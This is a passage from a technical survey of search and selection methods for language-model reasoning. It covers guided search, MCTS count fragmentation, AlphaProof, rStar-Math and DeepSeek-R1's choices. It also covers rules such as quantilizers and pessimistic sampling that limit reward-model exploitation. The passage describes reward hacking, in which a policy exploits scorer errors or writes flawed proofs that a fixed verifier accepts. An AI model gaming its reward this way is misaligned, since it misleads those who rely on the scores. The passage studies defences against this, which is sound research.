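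The measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. With a single finished solution, guided search did much better than repeated sampling, leading by more than 20 percentage points with the PRM on GSM8K. That lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated sampling overtook the value-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

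The decline was worse on harder problems. MATH has five difficulty levels, and Yu and colleagues also trained models without problems from level 4 or level 5, then tested them on the missing level. The table gives guided search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

| Problems | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
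|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, missing from training | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, missing from training | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

With one solution, guided search helped most on problems of moderate difficulty, which Yu and colleagues say agrees with *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. With 32 solutions, the value function's deficit grew steadily with difficulty and was larger on levels missing from training. The PRM did worse overall, but its deficit stopped growing after level 4, and leaving level 5 out of training made little difference. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels weakened the PRM.

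### Correct paths that the scorer discards

A beam search fails if it drops every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. Suppose a beam search takes ten steps and has a 95% chance of keeping a workable path at each one. It will reach a right answer in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of cases. If 5% of the policy's complete solutions are right, 18 independent samples will include a right answer about 60% of the time, and 32 samples will do so 81% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore eventually overtakes the beam search, unless a wider beam substantially improves the chance of keeping a workable path.

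Yu and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution several times and counted it as workable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the problems that the value-guided search failed to solve, depending on the model and problem set, the search had generated workable partial solutions and discarded them all. In the rest, the policy had failed to produce one.

As the number of candidate first steps grew to 256, more problems had at least one workable candidate, but the scorer's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Most failures occurred where workable paths were rare, which is where search should be most useful.

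Yu and colleagues also tried selecting paths at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive. This made DeepSeekMath's search keep a workable path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. They measured the improvement only at individual selection steps, not in the final results.

Guided search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so producing 4 finished solutions took about as much generated text as 32 independent samples. If both methods generated the same amount of text, repeated sampling would therefore overtake guided search even sooner.

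Coverage, however, favours repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if nobody can tell which. That is reasonable when a proof checker or a set of tests can find the right one. But a user who wants a single answer needs a way to choose it, and if the same imperfect scorer makes the choice, repeated sampling will also lose some of its advantage.

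### What visit counts measure in language

Tree search in language also has a problem that a better value function wouldn't fix. MCTS bases its exploration bonus on visit counts, which it keeps separately for each text. But a model can write the same idea in many ways, and each new wording starts with a count of zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this count fragmentation in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*.

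In one of their examples, branches A and B solve a problem by the same substitution in different words, while branch C uses a different method. A has eight visits, and B and C have one each. Their version of MCTS adds the following bonus to a branch's value:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{N_a}}$$

where N is the number of visits to the parent and N_a is the number of visits to the branch. With c = 2, as in the study, A's bonus is 1.10, and B and C each get 3.10. If A and B shared a count of nine, their bonus would be 1.03, and the search would favour the method that it had barely tried.

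Zhang and colleagues prove that this waste can be large. In their model, every wrong approach has m equivalent versions, and the right approach has only one. In the long run, a search with separate counts then loses m times as much reward as one with shared counts. The result applies to very long searches, but their language-model searches stopped after at most 128 iterations.

The proposed remedy, LPC-MCTS, estimates how familiar the model's internal state is. Whenever a state occurs in training, the program pairs it with a fresh list of random +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the state. The best prediction for a state that has occurred n times is the average of its n lists. The average square of the numbers in that prediction is about 1/n, so small outputs indicate a familiar state. Similar internal states give similar outputs, so different wordings of one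 idea can share a count.

Branches with the same reasoning do share counts, but only weakly. After 16 training updates on one branch, the estimated counts rose by 5.5% for branches with the same reasoning and fell by 3.2% for branches with different reasoning. The small network also stops learning before the final tests, so its estimates reflect how familiar a line of reasoning was in training, not how often the current search has tried it. The theorem assumes that shared counts grow during the search, so it doesn't directly explain the test results.

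Those results come from five sets of competition mathematics problems and two models that could also run code. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model and training | Direct sampling | Ordinary MCTS | MCTS with learned counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 27.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with LPC-MCTS | 24.3 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.0 | 59.7 | – |
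| Qwen3-4B, trained with LPC-MCTS | 54.0 | 63.8 | 66.5 |

Search still helped models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 30.5% to 27.4% before that training. It also helped much less on questions that required looking up facts, where ordinary MCTS raised the averages of two models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by only 0.5 and 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these questions offer fewer distinct lines of reasoning to explore.

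During the tests, the program scored solutions without a learned reward model. It gave +1 to those that reached the currently most common answer and −1 to the others, which steered the search towards the majority answer. The reported accuracy is the share of all 16 returned solutions that are right. If 60% of a model's solutions to a problem are right, direct sampling scores 60% on this measure, while a search that returns only the most common answer scores 100%. A majority vote over ordinary samples would also get that problem right, without a tree. The main results don't include such a vote, so the tree may contribute little to the gain over direct sampling.

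The search also used more computation than direct sampling. On 60 of the problems, ordinary MCTS with Qwen3-4B generated 81 million tokens to return up to 16 solutions per problem, or about 84,000 tokens per solution, whereas the limit for a whole response in training was 18,000. The comparison between the two kinds of count is much fairer, because both versions used the same scoring rule and the same limit on iterations. Search with learned counts was more accurate and generated 22% fewer tokens with Qwen3-4B and 42% fewer with Qwen2.5-7B, in roughly the same running time.

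### What reasoning models leave for external search

A reasoning model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within one long answer. This partly replaces tree search, without a separate scorer whose errors could be exploited. An external search therefore has to outperform the same model generating a longer chain of reasoning, which is a stronger baseline than the single short answers of 2023.

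*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with a majority vote over several answers, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 MATH problems. Reasoning length ranged from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Longer reasoning gave more accuracy per token, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the model could write all its answers at once.

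By default, tree search spends tokens on branches that it later abandons, and it has to score one step before choosing where to continue, which limits how much can run in parallel. Wei and colleagues warn that strong models already tend to overthink easy questions, and recommend searching only on problems that need it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also reported trouble using repeated rounds of Monte Carlo tree search to improve a model during training.

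The best case for external search is still a hard problem whose final answer a program can check.

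## What changes when search results are trained back into a language model or checked by a program?

A search guided by learned scores can fail because the scorer accepts a bad final answer or because the value function leads the search away from good ones. Checking the final answer with a program prevents the first error. Training the policy and value function on search results reduces the second, because they then learn from the cases the search actually reaches.

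### Proof steps as moves

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trains its language model on search results and also uses a program to check them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A Lean user builds a proof by typing short commands called tactics. For example, to prove that there is a prime larger than n, one tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean then displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

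In AlphaProof's search, the state is what Lean displays and an action is a tactic. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps still needed. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 7 more steps, the value is −7, because only the longer branch counts, rather than −10, the sum of both. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

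A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the value. The search selects tactics with nearly the same rule as AlphaZero, after converting the estimated value V into a score between 0 and 1:

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$$

With γ = 0.9, for illustration, a tactic that finishes the proof scores 1, and one that starts a ten-step proof scores 0.39.

Lean also makes it easier to search over text. Differently worded tactics often lead to the same Lean state, and AlphaProof merges them, which avoids much of the count fragmentation that affects searches in ordinary language. It also samples more tactics at states it revisits often, so it can still find a good tactic that the first sample missed. When a goal splits into several parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof fails if any part does. Unlike a game program, which has to commit to moves, AlphaProof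 keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any branch.

### Training on a million problems

The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The main training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language, several times each, to produce about 80 million formal statements.

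AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these statements, and the network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts. This is expert iteration with an exact check on every example. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), and the main training took about 80,000. By the end of training, the program could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more search.

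When a problem remains unsolved, AlphaProof can train on that problem and variants of it. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network then runs the same cycle of search and training on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in three sets: miniF2F, from high-school competitions; 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO); and 189 problems from the Putnam, a university competition.

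| Method and average compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

AlphaProof solved another 10 to 12% of the problems in the two harder sets when it searched 360 times as long. Training on variants for 500 TPU-days solved a further 15 to 17%, but used 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search. The gains also depended on the subject. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the past IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

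### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. The combined score was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants, far longer than human contestants get. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand, and for problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini language model proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another. For the hardest, it quickly disproved only 7%, so it had to find the right answer mostly by proving it.

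### Why a wrong value can't produce a false proof

AlphaProof's value function can be badly wrong. The network trains only on completed proofs and disproofs, so it gets no examples of dead ends and may score them too high. Suppose it estimates that a dead end is 3 steps from a proof, while the right path needs 20. With γ = 0.9, the dead end scores 0.81 and the right path 0.14. The search may spend its whole budget on the dead end and find no proof. The search can also miss the proof if the value function scores the right path too low.

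Lean would still reject a false proof, so an error here only wastes time. With a learned reward model, an equally large error could give the user a bad answer with a high score. More search also can't lower the success rate if the network and its random choices stay the same, because a longer search repeats everything the shorter one did before continuing. The beam searches in ordinary language had no such guarantee, and they lost to repeated sampling as their budgets grew.

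To keep the search fast, AlphaProof temporarily marks unfinished goals as solved, using a placeholder that could "prove" anything if it stayed in the finished proof. Hubert and colleagues therefore run every finished proof through Lean again, separately from the search, and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its writer intended. Suppose someone formalises a problem about a real number x and mistakenly includes the condition x² = −1. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof that x equals 7 or any other number. Hubert and colleagues found errors of this kind in miniF2F, including contradictory conditions and false statements, and corrected them before testing.

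Automatic translation makes such errors more likely. Before the 2024 olympiad, the translation system produced a correct formal statement on its first attempt for 60% of 50 representative IMO problems, but for only a third of those in combinatorics. A mistranslation does little harm during training, because the result is still a valid problem to practise on. It could be a serious failure for a user who wants to know whether a particular claim is true, and Lean wouldn't detect it. People have trouble with translation too, and experts failed to formalise one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on the first day.

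### Training step scores from search results

Most mathematical training data for language models has a weaker check, a known final answer. A program can compare answers, but a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use tree search to find better arguments and to train a scorer for individual steps.

Their policy writes each step as a sentence of reasoning with Python code, and the search discards steps whose code fails to run. Each rollout continues until it reaches a final answer, which scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A step's value Q is the average score of the rollouts that pass through it. If six of eight rollouts succeed, Q is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

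With so few rollouts, Q is a noisy estimate. If a step has a 75% chance of leading to the right answer and the rollouts are independent, Q has a standard deviation of about 0.3 after eight rollouts. That is precise enough to separate a good step from a hopeless one, but not to rank two good steps reliably.

Guan and colleagues therefore train the scorer, a "process preference model", to score better steps above worse ones rather than to predict Q. From the possible next steps after the same partial solution, they take the two with the highest Q and the two with the lowest. The high-rated steps must lead to a right answer and the low-rated ones to a wrong answer. They train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is also used to train reward models on human comparisons.

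The preference model worked slightly better than a model trained to predict Q directly. With the same policy, search solved 89.4% of 500 MATH problems using the preference model and 88.2% using the Q model. The difference is six problems, but the preference model also did better on the other six test sets.

### Four rounds of rStar-Math

Guan and colleagues repeated the cycle four times on 747,000 problems. In each round, they generated solutions by search, trained the policy on the two solutions with the highest average Q for each problem, and trained the scorer on the step comparisons. From the third round, the scorer also guided the search.

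During these searches, the known answers can correct the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the scorer gives a bad step an initial score of 0.9, and the next eight rollouts through that step all fail, each scoring −1. The total is 0.9 − 8 = −7.1, and the average over the eight rollouts is about −0.9, so the search moves to other steps.

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model improved. The last four columns give the percentage of problems the policy solved, alone and with search, on MATH and on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

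| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, policy | MATH, search | AIME, policy | AIME, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8 | – | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | 60.2 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

Most of the improvement in search came from the scorer. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy but replaced its scorer with the fourth-round version, the MATH score with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Replacing the policy as well added another 2.4 points.

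A model with 236 billion parameters generated the solutions in the first round, so part of the early gain came from imitating a much larger model. But that model solved 75.3% of MATH problems on its own, and the small policy had passed it by the third round, so imitation can't explain the whole gain. Some of the later progress on the training problems came from longer searches. In the fourth round, Guan and colleagues increased the rollouts on unsolved problems from 16 to 64, and then to 128 if needed.

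Tree search also produced better training data than ordinary sampling. Fine-tuning the original model on two correct solutions per problem gave 72.4% on MATH when the solutions were random samples, 73.4% when an outcome reward model picked them from 32 samples, and 78.4% when they came from the search. Guan and colleagues didn't give search and sampling equal compute, so more samples might have closed part of the gap. Feng and colleagues had found almost no difference in a similar comparison on easier problems.

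The known answers were also a source of error. After the fourth round, Guan and colleagues examined 20 of the problems that search still couldn't solve and found that 19 had wrong answers on file. Search hadn't reached those wrong answers, so no faulty solutions to these problems had entered the training data. A longer search might reach some of them, and the faulty solutions would then be added.

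When the system answers new problems, it has no known answers to check its solutions against. The preference model then guides the search and picks the final solution, so its errors can reach the user. Scores on MATH, AIME and one olympiad set levelled off or rose slowly as the number of solutions grew to 64. They didn't fall, but 64 is small compared with the numbers used in the overoptimisation experiments.

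rStar-Math's advantage over simpler methods was larger on harder problems. On MATH, it scored only one point higher than best-of-8 sampling, which reached 88.4% with an official version of the same 7-billion-parameter model and a reward model ten times larger. On AIME, with 16 solutions each, rStar-Math scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for best-of-16 sampling.

### A less consistent result

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, had tried a similar cycle with a different step score. Their value function predicts how far a partial solution has progressed towards a right answer. If v is the value before a step and m is the number of steps still needed after it, a correct step raises the value by

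$$\frac{1 - v}{m + 1}$$

and an incorrect one lowers it by the same formula. In a correct four-step solution, the value rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A step counts as correct if any branch after it reached the right answer, so a wrong step followed by a lucky recovery gets too high a value.

The researchers trained three language models for two rounds and compared them with models trained on correct solutions from ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved.

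| Model | Before training | Tree search, round 1 | Tree search, round 2 | Sampling, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned for mathematics | 29.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

The paper describes this as continuous improvement, which is true of the average score across MATH and two tests of science and general knowledge. On MATH alone, two of the three models ended with lower scores than they started with, although most of the training questions were mathematical. Llama's first-round gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model already scored 30.0% when its prompt included a few worked examples.

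The value function improved more reliably. After further rounds of training, selecting answers with it raised accuracy on MATH to 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for a majority vote at the same token budget. In both projects, repeated search improved the scorer more than the policy.

Other attempts have also found gains that shrank or required slow search. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) reports that accuracy generally rose with each round, but tree search was the slowest of the methods it compared. In *SPPD* (2025), which trains a policy on preferences between steps, the first stage added 2.8 points on MATH and a second stage added 1.2.

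### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped both methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step scores and tree search while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its January 2025 report lists both as unsuccessful attempts.

The report gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a policy trained on a learned step score will exploit the score's errors, so engineers have to keep retraining the scorer. The developers found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but their benefit in training did not justify the extra computation.

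To use tree search, they had the model divide its answers into steps, searched with a value model, and trained both models on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they limited the number of branches at each step, but the search then tended to get stuck on poor solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step, and without one, repeated search and training didn't keep improving the policy.

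DeepSeek-R1 instead learned mainly from complete answers that a program could check. Its training method, GRPO, needs no value function because it compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs using Reinforced Learning*). If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling. Training makes the right answers more likely. This avoids the risks of a model exploiting step scores or a value function misleading a search, but a model can still be rewarded for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning.

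Results from rStar-Math suggest that the value model matters a great deal, so DeepSeek's problem may have been its value model rather than the method. With rStar-Math's first scorer, trained on only eight rollouts per problem, search raised the first-round policy's MATH score by less than 6 points. With the fourth-round scorer, search raised the same policy's score by more than 17 points. A team that stopped after the first round could reasonably have concluded that tree search wasn't worth the extra compute. AlphaProof also shows that tree search can work with an open-ended choice of actions, since a Lean tactic can be any text.

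But neither system directly tests DeepSeek's explanation. AlphaProof's steps have clear boundaries, and Lean rejects invalid ones at once, whereas ordinary reasoning has neither advantage. rStar-Math used small models that wrote short solutions, not a large model that can check and revise its own reasoning. DeepSeek's report gives no measurements from the failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether a better value model would have changed the outcome.

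The objection to process reward models is strongest when their score is the training reward. During training, rStar-Math used the score only to guide the search, and it trained the policy only on solutions that reached the known answer.

Many developers followed DeepSeek's approach. The survey by Pan and colleagues lists DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5, QwQ-32B and several open replications of R1 as using rule-based rewards without search. Some of these also use an outcome reward model. Seven of the systems in the survey, including rStar-Math, use MCTS.

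### Training a verifier with the prover

Checking final answers doesn't help with problems that ask for a proof in ordinary language. One option is to train a verifier to grade the proof. If the verifier stays fixed, the prover can learn to write flawed proofs that the verifier still grades as correct.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, improves the verifier along with the prover. The verifier first learns from expert-graded proofs, and it must list the flaws it finds as well as give a grade. Another model checks whether those flaws are real, which discourages the verifier from inventing them. The prover trains on the verifier's grades and also learns to assess its own proofs. As the prover improves, its harder proofs become new training examples for the verifier, labeled by running the verifier many times.

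This reduces distribution shift, because the verifier keeps training on the kind of proofs it has to judge. It doesn't remove errors that the verifier makes in every run. Such an error could persist until an expert or a formal proof exposed it, much as KataGo's misjudgment of rings persisted in self-play.

DeepSeek reported that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. *Population-Evolve* (2025) describes an announcement that an experimental OpenAI language model had also solved five, for 35 of 42 points, with former IMO medallists grading its proofs. A year after AlphaProof's silver-level result, a system could reach gold level without writing its proofs in Lean, but human experts had to verify them.

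### Automating the whole cycle

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe the larger aim in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* as a fully automatic cycle in which a model gathers data, selects from it, trains on it and refines its answers. Their definition allows separate verifiers and reward models, as long as people don't have to label data during the cycle. They find that most research still focuses on one stage at a time.

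## Which selection rules and reward models resist exploitation?

Lean can check a proof, but a summarising assistant has only a learned reward model to score its answers, and those scores are sometimes wrong. To make these errors harder to exploit, engineers can change the selection rule so that it relies less on the highest scores, or train a reward model with fewer errors for a search to find.

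### Picking at random from the top answers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the "quantilizer" for cases where the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

*When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as a rule that ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. The summarising assistant could use its own policy as the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it could draw 100 summaries and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

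Let c(y) be the harm in answer y that the score ignores, and suppose it is never negative. The quantilizer drops every answer outside the top fraction and makes each answer inside it 1/q times as likely. Writing π₀ for the base policy, the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y \in \text{top } q} \pi_0(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

If the policy's unaided answers cause an average harm of 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes an average harm of at most 0.1, however inaccurate the score is.

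The earlier example, in which one answer in a thousand is flawed, shows that results depend heavily on q. The flawed answers score 6 but have a true quality of −3. Best-of-N reached its highest average quality, about 1.37, near N = 60.

| Fraction q | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.20 |
| 2% | 5% | 1.49 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.42 |
| 0.1% | 99% | −2.9 |

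With q = 2%, the quantilizer beats best-of-N at its peak, and drawing more answers doesn't make it worse. With q = 0.1%, nearly all the answers in the top fraction are flawed.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely as the policy does. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both multiply expected harm by at most 10, but the quantilizer's pick outscores 95% of the policy's answers on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10.

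No other rule with this guarantee can achieve a higher expected score. All the harm might come from a single answer, so a rule that guarantees a factor of 1/q can't make any answer more than 1/q times as likely. The expected score is highest when the top answers get as much probability as that limit allows. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work, rather than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

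The guarantee is only as good as the base policy, which must rarely make mistakes that the reward function misses. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. Rare disasters remain a problem. If one in a million of the base policy's actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could choose a disastrous action one time in a thousand.

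The limit is weaker for long plans. A system that applies q = 0.1 separately at each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence 10 billion times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* adapts the method to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, so the computation is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

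Soft best-of-N draws N answers and then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. If answer i has score r_i, its chance of selection is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At λ = 0 every answer in the sample is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

In the same example, soft best-of-N with N = 1,000 and λ = 0.8, which is close to the best setting, gives an average true quality of about 0.6, compared with −1.01 for best-of-1,000 and 1.49 for the quantilizer. A flawed answer is still about 120 times as likely to be chosen as an answer that scores 0, because the weights grow exponentially with the score.

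Soft best-of-N has two settings to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, an alternative with one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many answers.

Best-of-Poisson is meant to approximate the policy that RLHF targets, which has the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. Sampling from that policy exactly is impractical because it would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same expected score as that policy with at most 0.007 more KL divergence.

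Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to ranks so that they are evenly spread. This doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks, but it changes the policy that Best-of-Poisson approximates. Scores of 4 and 6 may have almost the same rank, while RLHF on the raw scores would treat them very differently. The result also concerns only the proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson can overoptimise just as best-of-N can, and it did so in their experiments.

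### Tuning the strength of selection

HedgeTune, from the same paper, searches for the selection strength that maximizes true reward. It relies on a theorem that average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger.

The theorem allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although the theorem's title calls reward hacking inevitable, only a rise followed by a fall matches the usual picture of overoptimisation.

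The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. In the example with flawed answers, quality falls and later recovers, so it has two turning points. Capping quality at a large value and adding a constant would satisfy the theorem's conditions without removing either turning point. The result from Gui and colleagues supplies the missing condition that true quality must change direction at most once as the score rises.

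For best-of-N, HedgeTune solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where r(u) is the true reward of answers at rank u. Increasing n takes probability from answers ranked below e^(−1/n) and gives it to those above. At n = 10 the dividing line is roughly the 90th percentile. The equation holds when the gain from the higher-ranked answers exactly cancels the loss from the lower-ranked ones. For soft best-of-N, the corresponding condition is that rank and true reward have zero covariance among the answers the rule currently picks.

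A solution can also be a point where true reward stops falling and starts to rise, so engineers should compare the true reward there with the true reward under weaker and stronger selection.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning with an artificial fault. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and, only among the top-scoring responses, made the true score fall as the proxy score rose. When the fault was limited to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N gave an average true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

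A more realistic test used small trained reward models as proxies for a larger gold model, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ gave a setting near the peak when true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

The main burden is collecting a set of answers with true scores, perhaps from human raters or a reward model that takes more compute. Engineers need to do this only once, but the setting may stop working if the policy, the reward model or the kind of prompt changes. A setting that is right on average can also be wrong for an individual prompt.

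### Coverage and pessimism

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure the model's error as ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over the original policy's answers.

The other quantity is coverage, which describes how often the original policy produces the answers that a better policy would choose. If π* is the better policy and π₀ the original, the coverage coefficient is

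$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

A policy that picks evenly from the best 1% of the original policy's answers has C = 100. A lower number means better coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule there is some true reward and some reward model for which the rule falls short of π* by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.05, which seems small. If all the error falls on the best 1% of answers, the estimated reward for each of them is off by 0.5. The reward model can then fail to distinguish excellent answers from mediocre ones, and the bound implies an unavoidable loss of at least 0.125.

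Best-of-N can achieve the best possible guarantee if N is chosen well and π* gives each answer at most a fixed multiple of the probability that π₀ gives it. It doesn't achieve that guarantee when coverage is good only on average, as measured by C, and it gets worse once N passes a threshold.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises the expected score minus a penalty that grows with C. If the penalty is β/2 times C, each answer's probability under the original policy gets multiplied by

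$$w(y) = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \hat r(y) - \tau\right)}{\beta}$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score and τ is a threshold that makes the weights average 1. The algorithm achieves this by rejection sampling. It draws answers from the original policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.55 and the largest weight about 4.5, so even the top-scoring answer becomes at most about 4.5 times as likely. Drawing more answers makes the sampling more accurate but doesn't raise this limit.

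On GSM8K, with one reward model and several policies, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then lowered it as N grew, while accuracy with the pessimistic algorithm didn't fall. The pessimistic algorithm still needs a good value of β, and it limits the boost to every rare answer, even those that are much better than usual.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues, in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise individual answers instead. Their method reverses a technique that rewards exploring agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal state at one of its layers, using the policy's ordinary answers as training data. Its predictions should be good for typical answers and poor for unusual ones. The adjusted score is

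$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

where T(y) is the reward model's internal state and P(y) is the small network's prediction.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the small network was trained only on GSM8K. It was tested on harder mathematics with MATH-500 and on a broad set of reasoning tasks with BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

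| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

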